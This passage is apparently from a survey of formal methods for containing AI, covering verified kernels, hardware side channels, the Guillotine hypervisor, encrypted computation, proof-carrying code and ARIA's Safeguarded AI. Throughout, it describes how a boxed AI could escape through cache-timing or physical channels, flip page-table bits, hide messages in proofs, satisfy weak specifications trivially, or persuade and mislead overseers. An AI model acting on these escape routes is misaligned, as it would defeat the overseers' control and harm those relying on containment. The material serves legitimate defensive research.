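Other systems track the data that an agent handles. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) attaches labels such as "public" and "confidential" to values, and functions with proofs in the language Lean check each call against a policy. The labels address the leak that the three PocketFlow rules permit. Text from a confidential file keeps its label, so a rule can stop the agent from passing it to a search tool.

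One of their test policies lets an agent send the public part of a report to Alice, once. The agent refers to stored values by name and cannot submit the private report while claiming to use the public summary. A failed attempt to send still uses up the permission. The tool that removes the private fields has to work correctly, because the checker accepts its output as public without examining it. The first version of the policy required public text and the right address, but it would have let the agent send Alice unrelated public text instead of the report. The proofs about the checker were correct, but they could not make up for a rule missing from the policy. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues fixed this by adding a rule about where the text came from.

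## The hardware and physical channels beneath the proof

The proved kernels, hypervisors and agent frameworks described so far run on processors, and each proof relies on a mathematical model of the processor. In seL4's model, memory is a set of numbered cells, and each instruction changes some of them according to a fixed rule. The model leaves out how long an instruction takes, how much power it draws and how warm the chip gets. It has to leave out a great deal, because nobody could reason about a complete description of a chip with billions of transistors.

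As with the password lock, a more capable adversary gains most from what the model omits. A boxed AI can experiment on the machine it runs on, and may notice behaviour that the manufacturer never documented or never knew about.

### What seL4 takes on trust

seL4's developers publish their assumptions, which makes them easier to check than most. The table sets the main ones, mostly from the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, beside the state of the work in late 2026.

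| Assumption | Does it still stand? |
|---|---|
| The handwritten assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on Arm) | Yes |
| The boot code leaves the kernel in a valid starting state (about 1,200 lines) | Yes |
| Caches and stored address translations do not change what the kernel does | Yes |
| No device overwrites memory that it should leave alone | Yes, though researchers are working on it |
| The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts | Yes, and some form of it always will |
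| The kernel runs on one core | Yes, with proofs for several cores due in 2028 |
| The compiler translates the C code correctly | Not on processors where the proof reaches machine code |
| The model includes every channel that could leak a secret | The developers know that it does not |

The assembly code handles entry to and exit from the kernel and operates some hardware directly. People have reviewed it by hand, but review can miss flaws, as this year's crash bug on older Arm processors showed.

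The team proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against a precise specification. A proposal on the programme for the seL4 Foundation's September 2026 summit would move decisions about memory and other resources out of the boot code and into a separate program that runs first. The kernel would then contain less unproved code, but the separate program would still have to be correct.

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device such as a network card copy data into memory without involving the processor. The driver tells the card which address to use. The page tables that confine programs do not apply to the card, so a malicious driver could give it an address inside the kernel, and the card would overwrite the kernel with incoming network data. The theorem would remain true, because it assumes that no device misbehaves in this way. The foundation therefore requires verified drivers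 for DMA devices. An IOMMU could block the write, but the proofs do not yet cover one. In an archived version of the list, Trustworthy Systems reported work on removing this assumption, and the group was still working on a clean IOMMU model this September.

The proof also makes the less obvious assumption that memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel itself is using it. The team justified this by proving a list of conditions. No proof checker confirms that the list is complete, a problem Lampson also had with his list of channels, and the foundation tells readers that they have to trust the team on this point.

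Hardware faults are even harder to exclude. A program that rapidly and repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. Suppose an entry in the page tables lets an AI use page 8, which is 1000 in binary. If the last bit flips, the entry becomes 1001, and the AI can now use page 9, which might belong to the gate. This can happen even when the kernel's code is correct. Heiser writes that if somebody can make the hardware misbehave like this, "all bets are off".

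The seL4 Foundation argues that people could in theory remove each of the assumptions about assembly, boot code and hardware management, since other groups have verified such code. Extending the proof to several cores will take longer, and the foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules that project to finish in the third quarter of 2028. But the proof will always rest on some assumption about the physical world, which people have to check by other means.

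### A leak that the model could not contain

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks on a feature called speculative execution. The function from the first section that adds up an array shows the principle. The proof that it never reads past the end of the array is correct.

A real processor, however, may start the next round of the loop before it has finished checking whether i is less than n. The value of n may take a while to arrive from memory, so the processor predicts the result of the check and carries on. If the loop has continued a thousand times, the processor will probably predict that it continues again, and may read the cell just past the end. When the check finishes, the processor discards everything it did based on the wrong prediction, and the total comes out right.

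The discarded read still leaves a trace in the cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If the instructions that follow use the forbidden value to choose another address to read, the contents of the cache will depend on that value. Another program may be able to work out the value by timing its own reads, because cached data arrive sooner.

The array proof covers only the instructions whose results the processor keeps, and its model has no cache. Much larger proofs have the same limits. The seL4 team completed its confidentiality proof about five years before Spectre was disclosed, and processors had been using speculative execution for much longer. The theorem had never covered timing, so Spectre did not refute it. But anyone who took "confidentiality" to mean that no secret could leak from the machine would have been wrong even before the disclosure.

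Such a leak could let the AI learn something the overseers need to hide, such as the random byte in Kumar's box, which determines whether anyone will read the answer. It could also let the AI signal to a program running outside the box on the same processor.

### Time protection

Operating systems protect memory by keeping programs out of each other's pages. In *Time Protection*, Ge (2018) argued that they should also protect time, so that nothing one program does can change how fast another runs.

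*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) illustrates the problem with two programs, a Trojan and a spy, that have no permission to communicate. The spy might fill the cache with its own data and then wait. The Trojan sends a one by reading a lot of its own memory, which pushes the spy's data out of the cache, and a zero by doing nothing. When the spy runs again, it reads its data and can tell from the delay which bit was sent, even though both programs have accessed only their own memory.

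Time protection combines three measures:

- **Partitioning.** The operating system divides the larger caches between programs. Each memory address belongs to a particular part of the cache, so the system can give the two programs addresses that never compete for the same part.
- **Flushing.** The smaller caches and the processor's records of past guesses are too small to divide. The system resets them to a fixed state whenever it switches from one program to another.
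- **Padding.** A flush can take longer if the last program changed a lot of data, so its length could itself carry a message. The system therefore waits until a fixed time, long enough for the slowest possible switch, before it starts the next program.

Ge built this into an experimental version of seL4 and found that it worked as far as the hardware allowed. The x86 and Arm processors that Ge tested had no instruction to flush many of the small components, and some of them could not be turned off either, so no software could close those channels. Ge's colleagues have since worked with ETH Zürich on an open-source RISC-V processor that has the missing features, including a single instruction that flushes everything on the core and then waits until a set time.

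Messages make the problem harder. Suppose the overseers pass documents to an AI through a shared page of memory that the AI may read but not write. The AI can still send information back, because its reading can push parts of the page out of the cache, and the sender can detect this the next time it uses the page. Copying every document to separate memory is slow, and reserving part of the cache for messages wastes space, so the Sydney group is using hardware that can flush a chosen part of the cache.

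A proof of time protection doesn't need to predict how long each instruction takes. It only has to show that the time one program observes depends on nothing that the other could have changed. This is noninterference, with the clock included among the things a program observes. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argued that such a proof was feasible on hardware that satisfies a suitable contract. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) described a plan to extend seL4's existing security proofs, which already assume that programs take turns of fixed length.

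The work is unfinished. In *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (2026), a talk from June, Sison reported that the group had defined the property and was still proving it for the abstract specification, with the proof for the C code to follow. The first approach, which recorded every address the kernel touched, broke seL4's existing proofs in more than 685 places beyond those the group had already repaired. The new approach avoids most of this breakage by relying on an invariant that the kernel's references never point outside a fixed set of addresses. These proofs cover only programs that do not communicate at all, and one-way messages are a later stage.

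Nobody has yet proved that seL4 has no timing channels, even on the one processor designed to make the proof possible. When somebody does, the theorem will cover only the components listed in the hardware contract, which leaves out heat, radio emissions and the fan channel Yampolskiy describes.

### Guillotine

Giving programs separate processors is another way to stop them signalling through a shared one. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor to run AI models that could threaten humanity. It has four layers, and the lowest is a new kind of chip.

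The chip has separate cores for the model and for the hypervisor, each with its own caches and memory. The model's cores have no wires leading to the hypervisor's memory, so no bug in the page tables could expose it. The hypervisor's cores can pause the model, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time, or cut its power. They can also prevent the model's cores from running any new machine code, which Mickens and colleagues intend as a barrier to self-improvement. But an agent could still write and run new Python programs, because an interpreter already on the machine carries them out as data, without new machine code.

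The second layer is the hypervisor's software, which Mickens and colleagues think people should formally verify. To use a network or a disk, the model writes a request to a small area of shared memory, and the hypervisor inspects it and operates the device itself. When the hypervisor connects to another computer, it presents a certificate that identifies the connection as coming from a potentially dangerous AI. It also refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors, so that models cannot work together to improve each other. Two models might still do so through an ordinary website that both can reach.

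The third layer is physical and has six levels of isolation. At the first level, the model runs normally. The second restricts its inputs and outputs, and the third removes them but leaves the model running so that people can examine it. The fourth turns everything off and disconnects the cables. The fifth damages the cables so that somebody has to replace them, and the sixth destroys the machines by fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse. The hypervisor and the administrators' console exchange regular signals, and if either stops receiving the other's signals, the system goes to the fourth level.

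Seven administrators control the levels. Relaxing the isolation takes five votes, and tightening it takes three. An AI would have to win over five administrators either to be released or to stop the others from tightening its isolation, since any three who remained could still tighten it.

The top layer is law. Governments would require dangerous models to run on Guillotine and would send inspectors to check the hardware and the kill switches.

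The design is a workshop proposal that would require new chips. It describes the processor cores in detail but treats GPUs, which perform most of a large model's computation, as devices that the hypervisor operates on the model's behalf. It also relies on a detector to recognise misbehaviour and raise the alarm, but does not specify the detector's design. An AI whose plans its overseers cannot recognise might never trigger the detector. Still, disconnecting a cable stops network traffic regardless of what the processor's cache is doing, which is an advantage over another layer of software.

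### Running the AI on encrypted data

Guillotine and time protection are designed to close the channels. Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) instead proposes allowing leaks but making sure they carry no information about what the AI is doing.

The method depends on computing with encrypted numbers. In a simple example, numbers wrap round at 100, like a clock with 100 hours. To hide 3 and 4, somebody adds a secret random number to each, say 50 and 20, which gives 53 and 24. A stranger can add these to get 77 without learning anything about the originals. Anyone who knows the secret numbers can subtract their sum, 70, to get the answer, 7.

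This trick handles only addition. Fully homomorphic encryption handles multiplication too, and together the two operations are enough to run any program on encrypted bits. Craig Gentry had recently found the first such scheme when Christiano wrote. It has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data and compute with them, and a secret key, which is needed to read the results. The box would work like this:

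1. The overseers encrypt the AI's code and everything it may read, and keep the secret key well away from the machine.
2. The machine runs the AI in encrypted form, and the AI writes its answer to an encrypted output.
3. After a set time, the overseers destroy the AI.
4. They run an automatic test on the encrypted answer and decrypt a single bit, which tells them whether it passed.
5. If it passed, they decrypt what the test allows them to see. Otherwise they decrypt nothing more.

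The security argument is that, if the encryption scheme is secure, the AI cannot affect the outside world in any way a computer could detect before anyone decrypts anything. If it could, someone without the secret key could watch for the effect and tell an encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program. Under a secure scheme, nobody can feasibly tell two encrypted programs apart without the key.

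The fan example shows why this is plausible. To send Morse code through the fan, an AI has to make the processor work harder at some moments than at others. Under homomorphic encryption, the machine carries out the same operations whatever the encrypted values are, so the AI cannot control the load, even if the overseers never thought of the fan. This is the only proposal here that deals with physical channels without needing a list of them.

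The secret key is a weak point. Any computation that uses it gives off radiation, and Christiano thought a sufficiently powerful AI with enough sensor data might recover the key from that. One of the remedies he suggested was to do these steps on a quantum computer. In the discussion below the post, he called the automatic test the weakest part of the scheme.

Encrypted computation is also slow. Christiano described the schemes of 2010 as very inefficient. Researchers have improved them a great deal, but some of the slowdown comes from the secrecy itself. An ordinary program that needs one cell of a million-cell array reads only that cell. In the simplest encrypted version, the machine has to process all million, because reading just one would reveal which cell the program needed. Likewise, the machine has to run both branches of an "if", because skipping one would reveal which branch the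 program took. A neural network has fewer branches than most programs, but it already takes enormous computing power to run without encryption. Even a hundredfold slowdown would rule out most uses of a frontier model.

The guarantee also depends on a hardness assumption, which is that no feasible computation can solve a particular mathematical problem. For Gentry's scheme, the problem concerns lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved that such a problem is hard, and a proof that any public-key encryption is secure would also settle P versus NP, a famous open question in mathematics. People believe these assumptions because experts have tried to break them and failed.

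That kind of evidence became weaker in July 2026. Anthropic reported that a Claude model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. At half strength, a scheme meant to need 2^128 steps to break needs only 2^64. HAWK signs messages and does not hide them, so this was not an attack on encrypted computation, and although HAWK also uses lattices, it depends on a different problem. But a box for an AI that is better at mathematics than its overseers should not depend too heavily on human mathematicians having failed to find an attack.

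If an assumption broke, the overseers would lose their proof that no signal gets out. That would be serious, but the box might still hold. The AI inside works with its own data and never sees the encrypted versions, so someone or something outside would have to decode them.

### How well can anyone model a machine?

Encryption avoids the need to model the physics of the machine that runs the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro's wider plan still requires that modeling, because they want proofs about physical devices and the adversaries who attack them. Omohundro and several critics have had a long argument about whether such proofs are possible.

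Omohundro holds that the basic physics is already known, relying on physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. The two theories have passed every test at energies below about 10^11 electron volts, and a chemical bond involves fewer than ten. Engineers build reliable models from these laws and know where each model applies, which is why bridges rarely fall down. Omohundro would encode those models in a proof assistant and calculate how much time and energy an AI would need to push a device outside the range where its model holds.

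The critics mostly accept the fundamental laws but object that nobody can use them to calculate how a real device will behave. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibre, friction and semiconductors, often found by experiment, and add a safety margin where no good approximation exists. One critic doubted that a brilliant student who knew only quantum field theory could predict the different kinds of ice that form under pressure. Another pointed out that small errors grow quickly in complicated systems, so even exact laws do not give useful predictions.

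Omohundro's best reply is that a proof can set limits without predicting anything. A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k has acceleration a = −kx/m when it is a distance x from its rest position. If its speed is v, its energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx². The energy changes at a rate of mva + kxv = v(ma + kx), which is zero because ma = −kx. The energy therefore stays constant, which proves, without simulating the motion, that the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its rest position.

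The reply works for a spring, but it is much less clear that it works for a computer chip, where the limit would have to cover every signal that billions of transistors could produce. Omohundro also concedes that adversaries make the problem harder. An engineer's model of a steel beam is reliable until somebody tampers with the steel, so it would have to include the ways of tampering.

Past leaks support the critics. Spectre and Rowhammer relied on known physics. Chip designers understood caches and memory cells very well, but the people writing models left out details that seemed not to matter. Knowing the laws of nature is not enough to decide which details a model should include. A small, simple device with generous margins, such as a switch that disconnects a cable, is a much better candidate for Omohundro's method than a processor.

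Practical work has done little to settle the question. In 2024, one critic bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that by the end of 2026 nobody would design and build a mechanical lock with a sound proof that it cannot be picked. The supporter later put the chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started.

### A verified box as one layer

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, accepts much of the criticism but still wants to build the box. Dougherty thinks an arbitrarily capable superintelligence could probably escape a verified box through side channels, and therefore compares verification to one slice in a stack of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but few holes run through the whole stack.

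Adding layers of containment helps more when the layers fail for different reasons. If two layers each have a one-in-ten chance of containing a usable hole, and the chances are independent, the chance that both have one is one in a hundred. But two verified programs on the same processor share its flaws, and even different processors can share a flaw, as Spectre showed by affecting chips from several manufacturers. A verified hypervisor, an encrypted computation and a cable that people can unplug have less in common, so an AI would probably need a separate discovery to defeat each.

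Dougherty's case also depends on the bet that there will be a period when AI systems are already far better than people at writing proofs but cannot yet take over the world. In that period, overseers could do far more verification than they can now, and the systems they had to contain might not yet be able to find a side channel that nobody knows about. The older advice against boxing assumed instead that AI would become overwhelmingly capable before a box could be of any use.

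## Answers that have to leave the box

Even if engineers closed every channel described so far, including reply timing and chip heat, the AI would still send out its answers. An answer can do harm if a person acts on it or a machine runs it.

A hospital might ask a boxed AI for a program that schedules operations. The boundary lets the program out because the overseers asked for it. The program then runs on the hospital's computers, with access to patients' records. The theorem about the boundary is still true, but it doesn't cover anything the program does after it leaves. Limiting the number of bits in each answer helps little, because useful programs are long.

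### An AI that knows nothing about people

One way to make an AI's answers less dangerous is to keep it ignorant of the outside world. The software engineer David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, argues that leaks into a box are much easier to stop than leaks out of it. Information escapes from a computer as heat, sound, magnetic fields and delays, and nobody can fully suppress them all. But an AI inside a computation has only its own program and the data that people give it. If the program is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result, and the machine runs it correctly, then every number in the computation would be the same on any machine, so the AI cannot use those numbers to learn about its surroundings. This is noninterference in reverse, with facts about the outside world as the secret and the AI as the observer.

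Dalrymple sets two conditions. The sandbox must have error-correcting memory and no clock, network access or source of random numbers. The training data must be just as likely to turn up in a very different universe. In Dalrymple's example, octopus-like organosilicon minds built the AI, and atoms obey Niels Bohr's 1913 model, which physicists abandoned long ago.

Probability theory shows why the condition on the data works. Let D be the training data, H the hypothesis that the AI is in the human world, and O the hypothesis that it is in the octopus world. By Bayes' theorem:

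P(H | D) / P(O | D) = [P(D | H) / P(D | O)] × [P(H) / P(O)]

Dalrymple's condition makes the fraction in the first pair of square brackets equal to one, so the odds after training are the same as the odds before it. A superintelligence could calculate these odds faster but would get the same answer.

Learning Go by self-play meets this condition. The program AlphaZero started from the rules of the game and improved by playing against itself, and those rules contain no facts about human psychology or viruses. Dalrymple suspects this is one reason people feel that even an arbitrarily strong AlphaZero would be harmless. A simulator of simple physics with randomly shaped objects would be more useful to engineers, but riskier.

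Readers of Dalrymple's argument looked for ways information might still get in, and one mentioned the Spectre attack. Dalrymple answered that such an attack needs a clock, or a substitute such as memory shared with another thread that keeps counting. Blockchains already run programs without either, because every computer in the network has to reach the same result.

Another reader pointed to rounding. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. An AI that added up a long list could therefore work out how the machine had divided the job among its cores. Dalrymple thinks alien engineers might well have chosen many of the same conventions for arithmetic. But every such detail reveals a few bits about the hardware, which might help an AI looking for a flaw in it.

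Memory errors matter less. Dalrymple cites rates of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours and estimates that training GPT-3 took one to three million device-hours, so the expected number of faults in the whole run was at most 0.06. Much larger runs would have more faults, but bits flipped by cosmic rays would not give the AI useful information about people.

The method's main drawback is that it makes the AI less useful. *I’ve updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, a post that builds on Dalrymple's argument, claims that the method doesn't reduce performance. Dalrymple had claimed this only about determinism. A critic of the post argued that an AI asked to design faster processors would need to know how existing factories work, which tools are available and what its customers mean when they write in English. Almost none of this would be the same in the octopus world, so the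 AI could work on only a few very narrow problems. The post's author conceded that this might be a big concern.

The method also can't be used on today's language models, because they have already learned from huge collections of human writing. Developers would have to train a different kind of system from the beginning.

### A proof attached to each answer

Overseers who need a well-informed AI can instead demand evidence with each answer. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) addresses a similar problem in operating systems, where a kernel has to run untrusted code. An application might want to install a packet filter, a small program that picks out the network traffic meant for that application. The filter runs fastest inside the kernel, but a mistake there could damage the whole machine. Existing kernels guarded against this by interpreting the filter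 line by line or by adding checks to it, and both methods slowed it down.

Necula and Lee's solution was proof-carrying code, a program delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys a stated policy. It works like this:

1. The kernel publishes the policy, along with facts that it promises will be true whenever it starts the program.
2. The program's author sends the machine code and a proof.
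3. The kernel goes through the code and calculates a logical formula. If the formula is true, every memory access in the program obeys the policy.
4. The kernel checks that the proof establishes this formula. If it does, the program runs at full speed with no further checks.

In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table in which every entry has a tag and, eight bytes further on, a value. A program may always read its own entry, but it may change the value only if the tag is not zero. The following program obeys the policy:

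```
tag = read(entry)
if tag != 0:
    write(entry + 8, new_value)
```

The kernel calculates the formula "the program may read the entry, and if the tag is not zero, it may write to entry + 8". Both halves follow directly from the kernel's guarantees, so the proof is short. If someone deletes the code that tests the tag, the formula instead requires that the program may write there whatever the tag is. That does not follow from the guarantees, so the old proof fails and no new one can replace it. Any altered program that still passes the proof check also obeys the policy.

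Necula and Lee wrote several packet filters by hand in assembly language. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took one to three milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than those made by any of the other methods they tested. None of the filters had a loop. A program with loops needs invariants, such as the claim about i in the array example, and somebody has to find them. Necula and Lee called automating proofs one of the most serious obstacles to practical use.

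Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, so a contained AI can find the proof and its overseers can check it with a program. The overseers don't need to trust the AI or understand how it found the answer. In 2024, Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford proposed a similar arrangement for coding assistants, in which the language model has to supply a proof of a chosen safety property with each piece of code it suggests. Their prototype automatically works out what the model must prove before each dangerous function call, so users don't have to write formal logic.

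Quinn Dougherty has built a small prototype of a box that works on this principle, called formal confinement. In *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, Dougherty writes that the AI can affect the world only by proving that its code meets the overseers' specification. The user writes a precondition, P, and a postcondition, Q. The AI replies with a program and a proof that if P is true when the program starts, Q is true when it finishes. The proof checker Lean then accepts or rejects the proof.

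For example, a user might want a program that sets m to the larger of two whole numbers, x and y. The obvious postcondition is that m is at least x and at least y. But the AI could satisfy it by setting m to x² + y², because the square of a whole number is never less than the number itself. Lean would rightly accept the proof, even though the program doesn't find the larger number. Adding the condition that m equals x or y makes the larger number the only possible result.

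The AI could still hide a message in its choice of program or proof, so it would be safer to run the program without reading it and delete the proof once Lean has accepted it.

The prototype's programs are written in Imp, a toy language for simple calculations. This setting is so restricted that it satisfies Lampson's confinement rules almost automatically.

Proving the programs correct took between 1.5 and 4.2 times as many tokens as writing them. Dougherty calls this ratio the verification burden. In *please measure verification burden*, Dougherty describes the problems measured so far as "too toy to count", and calculates a burden of five for seL4 from 20 person-years of proof and four of programming. The 20 years include work on reusable tools. Heiser's count of 11 person-years for the proof itself would give a burden of just under three.

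A burden of three to five would be affordable for a small gate. But Dougherty expects the average burden to vary by a factor of ten to a hundred across areas of software. At the upper end, companies would pay for proofs only at the narrowest and most critical points. The cost also depends on how good AI becomes at writing proofs.

The harder limit is what a specification can express. Dougherty is comfortable with specifications for pure functions, which take an input and return a result, but considers specifications for programs that act on the world to be far in the future. That looks a little pessimistic now that Ciliberto and colleagues have specified payments and hotel bookings, although their method needs a correct model of every tool. A chemistry lesson, unlike a sorting program, has no postcondition. Max von Hippel, who also wants to box AI with formal methods, acknowledges in *Proofs,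 Not Prayers* that these methods cannot stop a model from teaching somebody to make a chemical weapon.

Some people hope to avoid the remaining danger by using AI only to produce proved tools, but Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers this unstable. Anyone can turn a capable tool into an agent by writing a short loop that asks it which action to take next, carries out the reply automatically, and asks again. Somebody will do this as soon as such a tool exists.

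### Proving what an answer would do

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI, which judges an AI's output by its effects. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

A water company, for instance, might ask an AI for a rule to control the inlet of a 1,000-litre tank. According to the world model, the inlet supplies at most 50 litres a minute, customers always draw at least 10, and the gauge is accurate. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The AI proposes checking the gauge once a minute and closing the inlet for the next minute if the reading is above 950.

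The proof has two cases. If the level is 950 litres or less, it can rise by at most 40 litres, to 990, before the next check. If it is above 950, the inlet closes and the level falls. A tank that starts at 990 litres or less will therefore never go above 990.

This proof holds whatever the AI's motives were, but it depends on the gauge working. If the gauge sticks at 900, the inlet stays open and the tank overflows, even though every step of the proof is correct. The engineers could include the probability of a gauge failure in the world model, but only if they anticipated that failure.

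Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework only moves the problem, because its supporters must now show that the world model is accurate enough instead of showing directly that the AI is safe. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent their time examining specific threats. Moving the problem from a neural network to a tank can still be worthwhile, since people understand tanks much better. The objection is much stronger when the world model has to include human bodies.

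Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof that a sequence is safe before making it. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Andrew Dickson, who wrote a long critique of both proposals, argues that such a proof is far off because predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

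The simulation would also need to start from a detailed description of the body. Scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 billion one-terabyte disks.

A reader replied that Dickson had addressed a harder task than the proposed one of building a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving that does not require simulating a body. The machine compares each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and software proofs handle string comparison well. The reply is fair, but this weaker guarantee would not stop a new, AI-designed pathogen that was not on the list.

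Dickson's other main example is the 2021 Mars landing of NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out malfunctions caused by bugs in the lander's software, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. By these figures, perfect software would be a worthwhile improvement, but it would only reduce the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

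### Ordinary requests and a faulty server

A program's effects are hard to specify even when they don't involve biology or physics. In the debate about Dickson's critique, a supporter of proof-carrying code imagined a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database server on the internet. The server runs an old version of MySQL, a common database system, and the requests trigger a bug that nobody has discovered. It is hard to see how anyone could prove that a program will never do this.

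Proving that a program can withstand attacks requires considering every possible input to one known program, whereas proving that it is no threat to anything else requires considering every system it might contact, including undiscovered bugs. The proof checker would need the code of all those systems. Overseers could forbid the program to contact anything, but then they would again have a box that lets nothing out.

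Omohundro replied to another participant that the aim is to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. In the MySQL example, this means proving that no series of requests can make the server misbehave, so nobody has to recognise a dangerous one. This is much more manageable than proving the requests harmless, because the prover has the server's code.

However, it protects only the systems that somebody has verified, and Omohundro expects a dangerous transition while older systems remain in use. The other participant added that an AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden, and Omohundro agreed that this problem could be huge. His long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proved infrastructure, which would take extensive international agreement as well as mathematical proof.

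Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British research programme, has shifted in much the same direction. It is part of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, and Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

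In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA had cancelled an £18 million competition to develop the necessary machine learning because frontier models were improving so quickly that many of the required abilities would probably arrive anyway. The programme later also dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. The gatekeeper was supposed to be a safer alternative to that open access.

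Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, who became an adviser. In the new plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The £18 million now goes towards open-source tools that help AI agents write and check proofs, with the first applications in cybersecurity. ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will then attack the software. The programme ends in late 2027.

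The programme's theoretical researchers are still pursuing the idea of a world model, and are looking for a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical processes and chance. One kind of specification would limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. But the applications now start with software, which a model can match most closely. ARIA changed course because of the pace of AI and the prospects for agreement, so the change is only weak evidence about whether a gatekeeper would work.

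### Persuading the overseers

An answer can be accurate, in the right format and still misleading. Dickson notes that true statements and genuine photographs often mislead people when taken out of context, and that the developers of a world model cannot know in advance who will use a chatbot's reply or how. The overseers of a box at least know who reads the answers first. But to prove that an answer would not manipulate those readers, they would need a mathematical model of their own minds and an exact definition of manipulation, and nobody has either.

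The best-known evidence about persuasion is still the five games in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He won three, even though the gatekeepers had meant to refuse, so overseers cannot rely on simply refusing. We cannot infer from the games how often real overseers would give in, because the gatekeepers knew that no real AI would escape, and Yudkowsky kept the conversations private, so outsiders cannot judge what worked. His two losses are not reassuring, because a more intelligent player might have won those games.

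The games also test only the decision to open the box, and an AI might never ask to be let out. It could give excellent advice for a year, then recommend a design with a flaw that its overseers could not recognise. A voting rule like Guillotine's makes it harder to release the AI but does nothing about bad advice.

Overseers can reduce the danger by asking questions whose answers a machine can check, such as the prime factors of a number or a program that must meet a complete specification. The AI then doesn't have to persuade anyone that its answer is right. But much of what people want from a superintelligence is advice on medicine, engineering or policy, which no machine can fully check. To rely on such advice, they would need to know whether the AI was trying to mislead them, and they may not be able to tell from the text of an answer. Some researchers hope to detect deception by examining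 the model's internal computations.

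## Letting AI write the proofs

AI could make proofs about software take much less work than seL4's, which took 11 person-years. But the best provers may be the systems that the overseers want to confine, or others just as clever, and nobody would trust such a system's claim that its own sandbox is secure. The overseers can check a formal proof without trusting the system that wrote it, but they have to know exactly what it proves.

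### Finding and checking

Each line of a formal proof is either given or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Here is a very short proof about the gate that sends Y or N:

```
1. If the output is "yes", the gate sends Y.    (given)
2. The output is "yes".                         (given)
3. The gate sends Y.                            (from 1 and 2)
```

To check line 3, a program confirms that line 1 has the form "if A, then B", that line 2 is A, and that line 3 is B. It only compares symbols. A proof with twice as many lines of this kind takes about twice as long to check.

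Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because the prover has to choose every line. With ten plausible choices for each line, there would be 10^100 ways to write a 100-line proof, and most would lead nowhere. A good prover needs ideas to avoid the dead ends, but a checker doesn't. In a November 2025 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compared a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. He said that a checker can be written in 300 lines of Python.

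### A proof that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge says a printed version would be far too long for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. The mathematician Daniel Litt said that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

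Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* goes through the answers:

- **Is the statement the right one?** Alpöge used the version already in Mathlib, which someone else had written and which fits on one line.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file. One rebuild, on a machine with no network, matched the original byte for byte, over more than 61 billion bytes.
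- **Does it prove exactly that statement?** A tool called Comparator confirmed that it does.
- **Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?** Several independently written checkers accepted it. One of them, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 threads, or about 37 hours of computing. Alpöge and Claude had worked on the problem for about six weeks.

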